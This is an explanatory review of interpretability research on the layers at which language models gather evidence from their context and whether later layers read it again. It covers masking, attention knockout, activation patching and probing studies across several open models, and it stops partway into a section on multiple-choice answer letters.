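# Where Large Language Models Gather Evidence from Their Context, and Whether Later Layers Read It Again

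## How evidence travels through a transformer and how researchers trace it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. People often give such a model a document and a question to answer from it. To answer, the model must move information from the position of the relevant sentence to the position where it produces the answer. It does this through a stack of layers that run in a fixed order, around thirty of them in many of the small open models that researchers study.

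Researchers disagree about which layers move the evidence. Some experiments suggest that the model has gathered what it needs by the middle layers, and that deeper layers only work on what is already there. Others find that the model keeps reading from the context until close to the last layer, and still others find that the depth varies with the task, training or architecture. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) note in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* that if upper layers no longer need the earlier text, a system could save computation and memory by skipping attention there and storing less of the text's internal record.

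### The parcel in the red box

For example, a prompt might open with the passage "The parcel is in the red box", continue with the question "Where is the parcel?" and end with the options A (the blue box), B (the red box) and C (the green box). The answer is B, and only the passage shows this.

The model, a transformer like nearly all current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word such as "red" normally makes one token, while rarer words need more. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four for "Colosseum". Evidence tokens are the tokens that state what the answer depends on. Here they are the words of the passage, especially "red", because changing it to "blue" changes the right answer from B to A.

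Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which at the start encodes little more than the token's identity. Every layer adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. With h(i, ℓ) for the vector at position i after layer ℓ,

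h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the layer's attention part and m the output of its multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. Gemma-3-4B-it, the Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) examine in *MicroLens*, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. A prompt of forty tokens thus leaves a grid of 1,360 vectors to inspect. Since models differ in their number of layers, researchers often give a layer's place as a fraction of the total, so that layer 17 of 34 lies at a fractional depth of 0.5.

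Only attention moves anything between positions. The perceptron at the end of the prompt has no access to the vector at "red". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, build their method on this fact: whatever the last token needs from an earlier one has to pass through an attention step in some layer. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. In each head, position i produces a query q(i), and every position j that it may attend to supplies a key k(j) and a value v(j). The head scores each pair, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

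s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, j′)

output at i = Σ w(i, j) v(j)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and a last matrix maps the output back into the residual stream.

Each layer works on the vectors produced by the layer below. A head in layer 25 therefore receives the vector for "red" after 24 layers have processed it. By then, that vector may also encode that a parcel is involved, and the vector for the neighbouring token "box" may encode "red" as well. Much of this local mixing seems to happen early. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that heads in early layers direct a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do.

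### What the causal mask hides

Most chat models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The causal mask enforces this by setting s(i, j) to minus infinity whenever j comes after i. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the attention weight is also zero.

In the parcel prompt, the passage comes before the question, so the vectors at its tokens are the same whatever the question is. They cannot mark "red" as relevant to the question in advance, so later positions have to select it. A bidirectional encoder has no causal mask, so "red" can attend to the question in every layer, and its vector can reflect what the question is about.

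Prompt order therefore matters a good deal in decoders. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) ran 21 decoder models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four reading-comprehension tests. Accuracy was 14.72 points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after them. When the passage comes last, the option tokens cannot attend to it. The prompt's last token still can, yet accuracy was almost the same as when Ok and Lee deleted the passage. Encoders such as BERT showed a gap of only 0.02 points, which fits the explanation, although a model that answers near chance would also show no gap.

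Ok and Lee got stronger evidence by intervening on the decoders themselves. With the passage first, they blocked attention from the option tokens to the passage and left all other attention intact, and average accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%. The same models reach 54.54% with the passage at the end, where the option tokens can't attend to it either, so the block probably also harms accuracy in some other way. Even so, these models clearly rely on attention from the options to the passage.

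### Where a choice becomes readable

In a decoder, the obvious place to look for evidence is the last token of the prompt, the answer position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this is the only position with access to the whole input under the causal mask. The model's next token also depends on this position's final vector. To score the parcel question, a researcher multiplies that vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and compares the scores for "A", "B" and "C". The answer position therefore has to end up with information about both the right box and the letter that stands for it.

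An encoder can read out a separate score for each option. Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that Khan, P and Shaik (2026) dissect in *Deneb-Vritra*, has a marker token in front of each option. The input passes through 28 encoder layers and then two more layers that mix information across all positions. A small network then turns the vector at each marker into one score. The parcel question would have three markers, and the one at "the red box" should score highest. The model would not need to look up an answer letter. Laya's input format places the options before the text, an order that in a decoder would prevent the option positions from attending to the text.

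### The measuring tools

Lincroft and colleagues divide the techniques into observational ones, which record the internal state without changing it, and interventional ones, which change something and measure the effect on the output. Attention weights, linear probes and the logit lens are observational.

The attention weight w(i, j) is the easiest quantity to record. For the parcel prompt, researchers would add up the weights from the answer position to the seven words of the passage, layer by layer, and usually average over the heads. The sum shows where a head takes its input from, but it shows less about how much arrives, because a token can receive a high weight and still contribute little if its value vector is short. Zahedi and colleagues therefore built a viewer that multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector.

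Context masking removes a whole stretch of context from a chosen layer onward. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, add a term to every attention score,

s(i, j) + m(j), with m(j) = −∞ if token j belongs to the masked stretch and 0 otherwise,

and apply it in layer ℓ and all layers above. They repeat the run with ℓ moving upward and note where performance stops improving. If B still wins when the mask covers the passage from layer 20 on, those layers can do without direct access to the passage. It matters a great deal which stretch the mask covers. Sia and colleagues masked the worked examples in a translation prompt, in some variants together with the instruction, while the sentence to translate stayed visible. In a separate test they masked that sentence too, and GPT-Neo 2.7B and LLaMA 7B never got back to their normal quality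 at any starting layer. A model may be finished with the description of its task long before it is finished with the material.

Attention knockout is more selective. Geva and colleagues choose a reading position i, a source position j and a window of layers, and set

s(i, j) = −∞ in every head of those layers

while all other attention continues. In a 48-layer GPT-2 they used windows of nine layers. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject of a factual statement lowered the probability of the correct completion by up to 60% when the window lay in the middle-to-upper layers. The range of layers where such a block changes the answer is the reading window.

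The number of layers blocked affects the result, because neighbouring layers can do the same job. Khan and colleagues moved the name of each option in Laya onto another option's description, and their fine-tuned version followed the name in 66.9% of cases. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered this figure by 50.7 points, to 16.2%, whereas blocking any single layer lowered it by at most 41.2 points. Blocking attention to the evidence also shifts that attention to other tokens, because the weights must still sum to one.

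Activation patching replaces a vector and needs three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The clean run uses the passage with "red", and the researcher stores its internal states. The corrupted run uses the same prompt with "blue". The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that one stored state from the clean run takes the place of its counterpart. The outcome measure is commonly the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one, here B minus A, and the restoration ratio puts it on a scale:

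restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The ratio is then 6/8, or 0.75, so the patched state restored three quarters of the effect of the word "red". A ratio of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a ratio of 1 means it restored the full effect.

Repeating the patch at every layer shows up to which layer a position's state affects the answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of Russia and patched in the state of the token "Japan" from a matching prompt. Patches at layers up to 21 changed the answer to Tokyo, but from layer 22 the answer stayed Moscow because later positions already contained the information needed for it. The handoff depth is the first layer at which patching the answer position matters as much as patching the evidence. In *Evidence Integration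 in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) put it at 79% of the way up a Llama model and 81% of the way up a Qwen model.

Patching results depend on the direction of patching and on how the prompt is corrupted, neither of which a reader can see in a single plot. Copying clean states into a corrupted run shows which states are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into a clean run shows which are necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats this distinction as crucial. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: adding random noise to the key tokens and replacing them with similar words. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak under substitution, which hardly stood out. They recommend substitution because noise can push the model into states that never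 occur on ordinary text.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on internal vectors from many prompts. To find out where the colour of the box is available, one would collect the vectors at the answer position in layer ℓ, fit a weight vector u(c) and a constant b(c) for each colour c, and predict the colour with the highest value of

u(c) · h(i, ℓ) + b(c)

High accuracy on new prompts means that the information is present in a form that a linear readout can pick up. Some of that accuracy may come from the classifier's own capacity to learn, which is why careful studies add a control task with randomly assigned labels. Information can also be present without the model using it. In Laya, probes recovered the name of an option from its marker with at least 90% accuracy from the first layer. Yet blocking the markers' attention to the names anywhere in the first eight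 layers changed the model's choices by at most 0.6 points, and the reading that affected those choices took place in the middle of the network.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final step to an intermediate vector, in the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) roughly

softmax( norm(h(i, ℓ)) · W )

where norm is the final normalisation and W the unembedding matrix. The result is the distribution over next tokens that would follow if the model stopped at layer ℓ. At the answer position of the parcel prompt one could watch for the layer at which "B" takes the lead. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information on which the model relies may never show up as a top-ranked token.

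The lens is also weak in the lower half of a network. Lad and colleagues, working with Pythia, GPT-2 and Phi models, saw very little progress towards the final prediction before about half depth, although other methods show that the model builds much in those layers. An unreadable vector in layer 8 is therefore poor evidence that the model has gathered nothing. Refined lenses partly fix this problem. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the tuned lens learns a map from each layer to the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which multiplies h(i, ℓ) by the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final vectors, and then applies the usual last step.

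### Three meanings of revisiting

Suppose the main reading window for the parcel question covers layers 12 to 18, and somebody claims that layers 19 and up revisit the passage. This can mean that attention weight in those layers still falls on the passage tokens, that blocking this attention changes the answer, or that altering the passage tokens' vectors in those layers changes the answer. Papers use all three meanings, often in similar words, but the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

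In Laya, markers can attend heavily to a text without that attention affecting accuracy. In layer 27, the last of the encoder, 32.6% of the markers' attention falls on the text that the question is about. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the markers to the text in that layer and the 27 before it, and accuracy stayed at 90.3%. Since the question is about the text, its content must have reached the markers through other tokens or in the two mixing layers after the encoder, which the block did not cover.

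An experiment on arithmetic shows that blocking attention to earlier tokens can have a different effect from altering those tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave sums of single digits to Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics. When they froze all tokens before the current one at layer 16, so that later layers received the layer-16 vectors unchanged, performance stayed close to normal. When they instead skipped the attention step from a chosen layer onward, performance dropped to chance, whichever layer they started from. Performance evidently still depended on attention in the upper layers, but not on anything those layers would have added to the earlier tokens. Skipping attention is a blunt tool, though, because it removes access to every token and not just to the evidence.

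"Altering" a token's state can also mean different operations. Freezing keeps the token's content and only stops it from developing further. In the same experiment, replacing the earlier tokens with random vectors seriously harmed performance except in the top tenth of the layers, because it destroys their content. Swapping in a state from another prompt, such as "blue" for "red", replaces the content with something equally plausible. Freezing can leave a model's output intact even when the other two operations change it, so the freezing result alone does not show that later layers have stopped reading the earlier tokens.

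Null results from blocking need similar care. If the model still chooses B when the passage is masked from layer 19 onward, it can reach that answer without reading the passage in those layers. Without the mask, it may well still read the passage there, with late heads copying information that the answer position already holds. And if the mask blocks only the direct route from the passage to the answer position, a changed vector at "red" can still change the answer through the option tokens.

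## The case that evidence is gathered by the middle layers

Suppose a decoder answers the parcel question in two phases. In the lower and middle layers, attention carries "red" from the passage to the answer position, directly or through other tokens. The upper layers use this information to connect the red box with option B and raise the score of the letter "B". In its strongest form, this view predicts that the passage tokens have no influence on the answer after the first phase. A researcher could block all attention to them in the upper layers, or overwrite their vectors there with those of another passage, and the model would still choose B.

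This order makes some sense because the layers run once, from bottom to top, so any remaining work on a piece of evidence must happen in the layers after it arrives. If the question requires further steps, such as recalling a capital or adding numbers, the evidence has to arrive early enough to leave layers for them. Copying a word from the passage takes fewer steps and could start later. A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task it was measured on.

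### Masking the instructions and examples

In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), Sia, Mueller and Duh looked for the layer at which a model has worked out what task it is supposed to do. They gave each model five worked examples, such as English sentences with French translations, and then a new sentence to translate. The prompt used only the neutral labels "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to infer the task from the examples or, in some variants, from an instruction. They applied context masking to the examples or instruction, varying the layer at which the masking started. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and checked whether generated programs worked.

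Translation scores were close to zero when the mask started in the lowest layers. Around the middle of the network, starting the mask a few layers higher raised scores steeply, and these jumps accounted for more than 80% of the best score a model could reach. Starting it higher still barely changed the scores.

| Model | Task | Layers | Scores level off at about | Fractional depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
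| GPT-Neo 2.7B | translation | 32 | layer 25 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM 3B | translation | 30 | layers 15 to 20 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | translation into English | 32 | layer 13 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | translation into French | 32 | layer 16 | 0.50 |
| StarCoder2 3B | writing Python code | 30 | layer 19 | 0.63 |

Performance levelled off between layers 20 and 23 in the 7B version of StarCoder2. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the number of examples did not affect the layer at which this happened, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 levelled off in the same place as the base model. Llama 2, which writes code poorly, improved only gradually on the programming task as the mask moved to higher layers, so a sharp boundary may require a model that is good at the task.

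A training experiment points to similar layers. Sia and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a time and trained those weights to make the model translate without any instruction. This worked best in the early to middle layers, just below the point where the masking curve levels off, and the upper layers apparently come too late to tell the model what to do. When they halved the training data to 400 sentence pairs, training succeeded mainly in layers 10 to 15 for translation into English and failed in every layer for translation into French.

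They also worked out what a system would save by dropping the examples once they are no longer needed. For a model with n layers, a prompt with k examples, and a layer r from which the mask does no harm, the saving is roughly

(n − r)/n · k/(k + 1)

where the second factor is the share of the prompt that the examples take up. For Llama-3.1-8B translating into French with five examples, they set r at 14. That gives 18/32 · 5/6, or about 47%, which they report as 45% in the abstract and as roughly 50% in the main text.

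Because these masks left the sentence to translate visible, the plateau marks the depth at which the model has recognised its task. It does not show when the model stops reading the sentence. In the parcel prompt, the equivalent would be to hide an instruction such as "answer with one letter" and keep the passage visible.

A control experiment by Sia and colleagues suggests that evidence gathering ends much later. They masked the sentence to translate, which is the closest thing to evidence in these prompts. The scores of the Llama-3.1 models started to rise at much later layers and climbed slowly, often levelling off only a few layers before the end. GPT-Neo, BLOOM and StarCoder2 showed far less recovery. Translation may exaggerate the need for late reading, because each new output word draws on a different part of the source sentence, whereas the parcel question needs only one letter as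 an answer.

### Random vectors and a swapped country

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested the question more directly by altering every token before the current one, including those in the material. They used three 32-layer models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, and used Llemma-7B only for arithmetic. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens with random ones of the same length, or shuffled the numbers within each vector. The layers above then ran as usual.

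If the model still answers correctly, it had gathered enough evidence by that layer. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because heads in the upper layers still attend to the earlier positions and now bring in noise, which could spoil an answer that was already complete.

Their clearest results come from 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?". All three models kept their normal accuracy when the noise entered in the top 30% of the layers, or when freezing began anywhere in the top half. Lower down, each model had a critical layer below which it performed almost at chance and above which it improved steeply. That layer ranged from layer 8 for Llama 2 under freezing to layer 25 for Yi under shuffling.

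They then replaced the vector of "Italy" with the vector of "France" from a matching prompt, taken at the same layer. When the replacement was made in roughly the lower two thirds of the network, the models switched to "Paris", but when it was made in the top third, they still answered "Rome". This is better evidence than the noise test because "France" is just as plausible as "Italy" in that position, so a late head that still took the country from there would receive a usable but wrong one. Evidently no such head had enough influence to change the output.

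However, the prompt doesn't contain the capital. The model has to identify the country before it can recall the capital from its weights, so it needs to gather evidence early. It wouldn't need to do so if a passage stated the answer.

That makes SQuAD the most relevant of their tests. Each of its questions comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and the model has to reproduce the right words. On 1,000 such questions the three models behaved quite differently:

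- Llama 2 matched its normal score with freezing from about layer 20, and with noise from layers 25 to 27.
- Yi matched it with freezing from layer 25, but never quite got there with noise.
- Mistral needed 30 of its 32 layers before freezing became harmless, and it never recovered fully with noise.

The often-quoted finding that losses are small in the final 30 to 50% of the layers therefore describes the capital questions well but reading comprehension poorly. Even in Llama 2, the most tolerant of the three models, noise became harmless only at a fractional depth of about 0.8.

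Summarising news articles was another exception. Noise substantially lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral, although Llama 2 tolerated freezing in the top 30% of its layers. The single-digit sums described earlier were the most extreme exception. SQuAD answers and summaries are often several words long, and the model may need to read the text again for each word, as in translation. That can't explain the arithmetic result, since those answers were single digits.

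Skipping the attention step altogether had reduced Llemma to chance on those sums, but on capitals, SQuAD and summaries it had much the same effect as shuffling. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model may have to keep attending in arithmetic because every token matters to a sum.

### Addition without late attention

Two later studies of arithmetic in Llama models suggest the opposite. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave the base version of Llama-3-8B prompts such as "Calculate: 347+285 =" and read off a single token. Llama-3 represents every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so that token can contain the complete sum. The model gets about 99% of these sums right.

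Yan first patched activations between two prompts with different sums, replacing either the vector at the last token or the vectors at all earlier tokens with those from the other prompt. Up to layer 16, patching the last token never produced the other prompt's result, while patching the earlier tokens produced it in about 99% of cases. From layer 17 on, patching the last token produced it every time, and patching the earlier tokens almost never did.

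Next, Yan set the attention output to zero at every position, from a starting layer through the top layer, and left the perceptrons running. According to the text, this is harmless when the starting layer is 17 or higher and ruins accuracy when it is 16 or lower. In the results table, the boundary is one layer higher. Accuracy is about 0% with attention zeroed in layers 17 to 32 and at least 99.9% with it zeroed in layers 18 to 32.

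The table is probably right, because it fits the patching result. If the last token doesn't determine the sum after layer 16 and fully determines it after layer 17, the attention step in layer 17 must have delivered something essential. It makes little difference to the argument whether the model can do without attention in its last 16 layers or its last 15.

Together, the two tests make this unusually strong evidence. Removing attention at every position above the boundary blocks indirect routes as well as the direct one, so no intermediate token can relay the numbers. On its own, this test would show only that the model can answer without late reading. In the patching test, the model was intact and its late heads could read the numbers of a different sum, but the answer still did not change.

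This also casts doubt on the explanation that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave for Llemma. Every digit matters in three-digit addition as well, yet Llama-3 needs no attention in its upper layers. The results may conflict because the models differ. Llemma was trained differently and solved only about 80% of its two-number sums. Neither paper tests what causes the conflict.

Addition resembles answering from a passage in one respect, which is that the model has to get the two numbers from the prompt, so they are evidence tokens in the full sense. But the numbers are always in the same two positions, with no sentence to interpret and no distracting text around them. Yan also warns that attention could matter again for longer answers, because later output tokens may depend on different information.

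### Fifteen layers of waiting and two of transfer

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how little a model needs to move information between tokens. They tested mainly Llama-3-8B, on arithmetic problems with one-token answers, such as 42 + 20 − 15. They stripped the model down in three steps.

In the "waiting" step, no token may learn anything specific about the other tokens for the first L layers. Simply cutting attention would put the model into states that it never meets in normal use, so they replaced each vector with an average:

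h̃(i, L) = average of h(i, L) over prompts with the same token at position i and random numbers elsewhere

For "42" in the example, the average would be taken over many prompts that start with 42 and continue with other numbers. It still reflects that 42 is the first number in a sum of three, but it contains no information about the 20 or the 15. With each of four simpler ways of making tokens wait, the model got no answers right.

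During the "transfer" step, only the last token can attend to the others. Afterward, like the other tokens, it can attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues kept this marker available throughout because removing it severely disrupts the model for unrelated reasons.

On sums of three numbers, Llama-3-8B's transfer of information could be delayed for 15 layers with almost no loss in performance, but performance collapsed when the delay was extended to 16. After the 15-layer delay, two layers of transfer were enough, and the stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solves. These two are the sixteenth and seventeenth layers, numbered 15 and 16 when counting from zero. This agrees with Yan, who counts from one and finds the last essential attention step in layer 17.

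They also tested the two layers in the full model by blocking the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time, leaving everything else intact. Accuracy dropped sharply on every type of problem when they blocked this attention in layer 15, and on all but two types when they blocked it in layer 16. Most heads in these layers were dispensable. In the stripped-down model, five of the 64 were enough to preserve about 95% accuracy on sums of three numbers. Three heads mattered most, each attending to one of the numbers.

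Under the logit lens, the correct answer does not appear reliably among the top three tokens until around layer 24, about eight layers after the transfer. In between, the model seems to do the calculation at the last token. The two-phase view therefore holds up well for these sums, except that the lower half of the network doesn't need to gather the numbers. The whole transfer takes place within a few layers near the middle.

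The burst of transfer is less concentrated in two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B. For these, Mamidanna and colleagues had to end the waiting after nine layers and allow seven or eight layers of transfer, and the reduced versions still solved only 62% and 65% of the additions that the full models got right. As in Llama, the transfer was over after 16 or 17 layers, but it started earlier and took longer. The reduced circuit was also weaker on multiplication in Llama, where it recovered 71% of the full model's correct answers in Llama-3-8B and 50% in Llama-3.1-8B.

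The circuit's failure on ordinary prose is a more serious problem for the present question. The circuit works perfectly on "What is the sum of A and B?", with numbers in place of the letters. But on word problems in which John has some cookies, Jane has some more and the model has to complete "Together they have", the circuit gets 0.5% right, while the full Llama-3-8B gets 99.8%. On short Python programs that add two variables, the circuit gets 0.1% right.

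The failure does not show which restriction caused it. The circuit blocks mixing between neighbouring tokens in the lower layers and reading in the upper ones. The parcel prompt probably needs early mixing, because the vector at "red" has to reflect that it describes the parcel's box. It may not need late reading, but the arithmetic circuit can't settle this because it fails when the numbers appear in a story.

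### Evidence in an image

*Thinking Once Is Enough* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about images. This task is more like reading a passage, because a few relevant tokens sit among many irrelevant ones. The models turn each picture into a long series of tokens and place it before the question. The main diagnostic test is V\*Bench, which has 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in crowded, high-resolution images, for example the colour of a distant motorcycle. A hand-drawn box around the object in each image shows exactly which tokens hold the evidence.

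At one layer after another, they kept only the image tokens inside the box, kept the same number of tokens at random, or removed the tokens in the box and kept the rest. At most depths, keeping only the box gave much better answers than keeping random tokens, and in some cases better answers than keeping the full image. Removing the box lowered accuracy even though nearly all of the image remained. The damage was greatest in the early and middle layers. In deeper layers, the results of all three interventions moved back towards those of the untouched model.

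The two-phase view predicts that last trend, because once the question and answer positions have collected the content of the box, it no longer matters whether the box is still there. The comparison with random tokens also rules out the simpler explanation that a shorter input alone helps or hurts the model. The interventions left all text tokens in place, including the answer options, which may have collected evidence from the image by then.

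Mao and colleagues then built a method that needs no hand-drawn box. The model processes the whole image up to a middle layer (layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 19 in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B). The method then finds the image tokens that receive the most attention from the words that name objects in the question and from the question's last word. These tokens continue to the upper layers unchanged. The method divides the rest of the image into an 8 × 8 grid and averages the remaining tokens in each cell into one. On average, this leaves about a fifth of the image tokens.

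Accuracy on V\*Bench rose from 79.1% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 82.7% to 85.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Without the averaged background, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mean score on three benchmarks fell by 3.3 points, probably because many questions are about how one object relates to another.

Discarding four fifths of the image tokens half-way up the model improves its score by almost ten points. The method changes only what the layers above the middle can read, so if those layers took nothing further from the image, removing tokens would not change the answers. The gain therefore suggests that the upper layers of the ordinary model still read the image tokens and that part of what they pick up is harmful, which means the result is not further support for early gathering.

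Mao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the attention weights. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attention density inside the box was 163 times what an even spread over the image would give at layer 15, but only 12 times at layer 28. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 58 times at layer 19 to less than an even share at the end. Mao and colleagues regard the decline as a fault, in which irrelevant parts of the image crowd out evidence that the model still needs. A supporter of the two-phase view could reply that the model no longer needed to attend to the object, but the gain in accuracy favors Mao and colleagues' explanation. They limit the claim to cases where the image tokens contain the relevant detail.

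### How far the result depends on Llama

Most of the support for the view that evidence gathering ends early comes from a single family of models. The 8B versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 have 32 layers, and gathering ends somewhere between layers 13 and 18, both for recognising a translation task and for adding numbers. The agreement between such different methods is impressive, but it could reflect how Meta trains its models more than anything about transformers in general.

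*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) compares three models on the same test. The questions link two facts, as in "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?". To answer, the model must work out the country at the phrase that describes it, and later layers must read it from there. For each model, Shi took 242 to 277 such questions that it had answered correctly and blocked all later tokens from attending to that phrase from a given layer onward. Reading counts as finished at the first layer from which this blocking leaves at least 90% of the answers correct.

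In Llama-3-8B this was layer 18 of 32 (0.56 of the network), with 95% of the answers intact, which agrees well with the arithmetic studies. Qwen3-8B needed 26 of its 36 layers (0.72), and Qwen2.5-7B needed 24 of 28 (0.86). The end point for the same question format can therefore fall in the middle layers or rather late, depending on the model.

The 90% threshold is also a little lenient. When Shi blocked attention to the phrase from the early layers on, the models lost only 40 to 48% of their correct answers, so more than half of those answers hardly depended on that attention. A remaining loss of 10% would be about a quarter of the largest loss the block can cause. The phrase also only describes the country, and the model has to supply the name from memory, so this task too is quite different from finding "red" in a passage.

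Llama may also keep gathering evidence after the middle layers on longer texts. In *Probe and Skip*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) switched off attention updates in the deep layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for long prompts. Doing so for every token except the last made little difference, but including the last token reduced accuracy sharply. The earlier tokens' representations were complete by then, but the last position, which produces the answer, still depended on attention. Switching off its attention removes access to the whole prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the last token needed the evidence or something else.

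## How answer options collect information in multiple-choice questions

In the parcel question, the options come between the passage and the answer position. Their tokens can collect "red" from the passage in one layer and pass it on in a later one, which would make them relay tokens. The layers where the options collect evidence may then matter as much as the layers where the last token does, and these may be different layers.

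### Label words in worked examples

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of relay in prompts for classifying short texts. Such a prompt might contain a positive and a negative film review, each followed by its label, and then a new review for the model to label. In a decoder, each label word ("Positive" or "Negative") can attend to its review because the review comes first.

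The main model was GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-J, with 6 billion, served as a second case. To measure how much the connection from position j to position i matters in a given layer, Wang and colleagues computed

importance(i, j) = | Σ w(i, j) · ∂L/∂w(i, j) |

where the sum runs over the layer's heads and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. A connection scores high if it has a large attention weight and if the loss would react strongly to a change in that weight. In the shallow layers, the connections from the example texts to the label words scored high and those from the label words to the last token scored low. In the deep layers, the connections from the label words to the last token dominated. "Deep" is a broad term here, since it covers everything from layer 25 of 48 upward.

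An intervention supported the first half of this account. When Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to any earlier text in the first five layers, the models' output changed considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers had little effect, as did blocking randomly chosen other words.

They also tested whether the label words hold enough information for the model to do the task. They computed the vectors of the full examples, kept only those at the label words and at format words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and deleted the rest before the model processed the new text.

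| What the model keeps of the examples | GPT-J: same label as with full examples | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT2-XL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 100% | 56.8% | 51.9% |
| vectors at label and format words | 89.1% | 55.6% | 45.0% |
| vectors at random words and format words | 49.0% | 31.5% | 40.0% |
| label and format words as plain text | 53.5% | 40.8% | 38.8% |

The comparison with plain text is important because the words are identical, but only the stored vectors could absorb information from the examples. In GPT-J, these vectors work almost as well as the full examples, while the loss is larger in GPT2-XL. Keeping the label words without the format words did not work, apparently because the model then had no indication of what kind of word to produce.

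Labels can collect information even when they have no meaning themselves. Wang and colleagues replaced them with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task for LLaMA-33B, and the same pattern appeared. But the labels in these prompts mostly collect a description of the task. The review that the model has to classify stays visible throughout, as the sentence to translate did in Sia and colleagues' masking experiments. The result shows that a few tokens can stand in for a long stretch of context, but not that they do so for a passage that contains the answer.

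### A letter comes before its option

In multiple-choice prompts, each option's letter comes before the text it stands for. In "B (the red box)", the causal mask therefore lets the vector at "B" draw on the passage, the question and option A, but not on "the red box". Any token that collects information about option B as a whole must come later, such as "box" or the line break after it.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked at how Chinchilla, an 80-layer model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, gets around this on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. One might expect the letter to move forward into its option's text, where the last token could pick it up together with the content. Instead, the heads that favour the right answer attend from the last token to the letter itself. Lieberum and colleagues propose that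 two groups of heads work in sequence at the last token:

- "Content gatherer" heads, the most prominent of them in layer 24, attend to the text of the correct option and bring its content to the last token.
- "Correct letter" heads, the strongest of them in layer 40, use this content to find the matching letter and raise its score.

The two steps therefore occur at fractional depths of about 0.3 and 0.5. The paper describes its evidence for the content gatherers as preliminary, and parts of the proposed circuit are still hypothetical.

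Results from smaller models of the same family suggest that finding the right letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. Chinchilla 7B chose the right letter in 26% of cases, close to chance with four options, but reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70B model reached 68% by letter and 65% by text. The 7B model also performed at chance on an artificial test where it only had to pick the option that repeated a given word, which required no knowledge.

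### The layers that choose the letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) traced the answer letter through three open models, Olmo (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion). They used MMLU, HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and Colors, a test they built for the purpose. A Colors prompt reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and lists four colours. All the models could name the colour when they didn't have to give a letter, so any error on Colors comes from having to give one.

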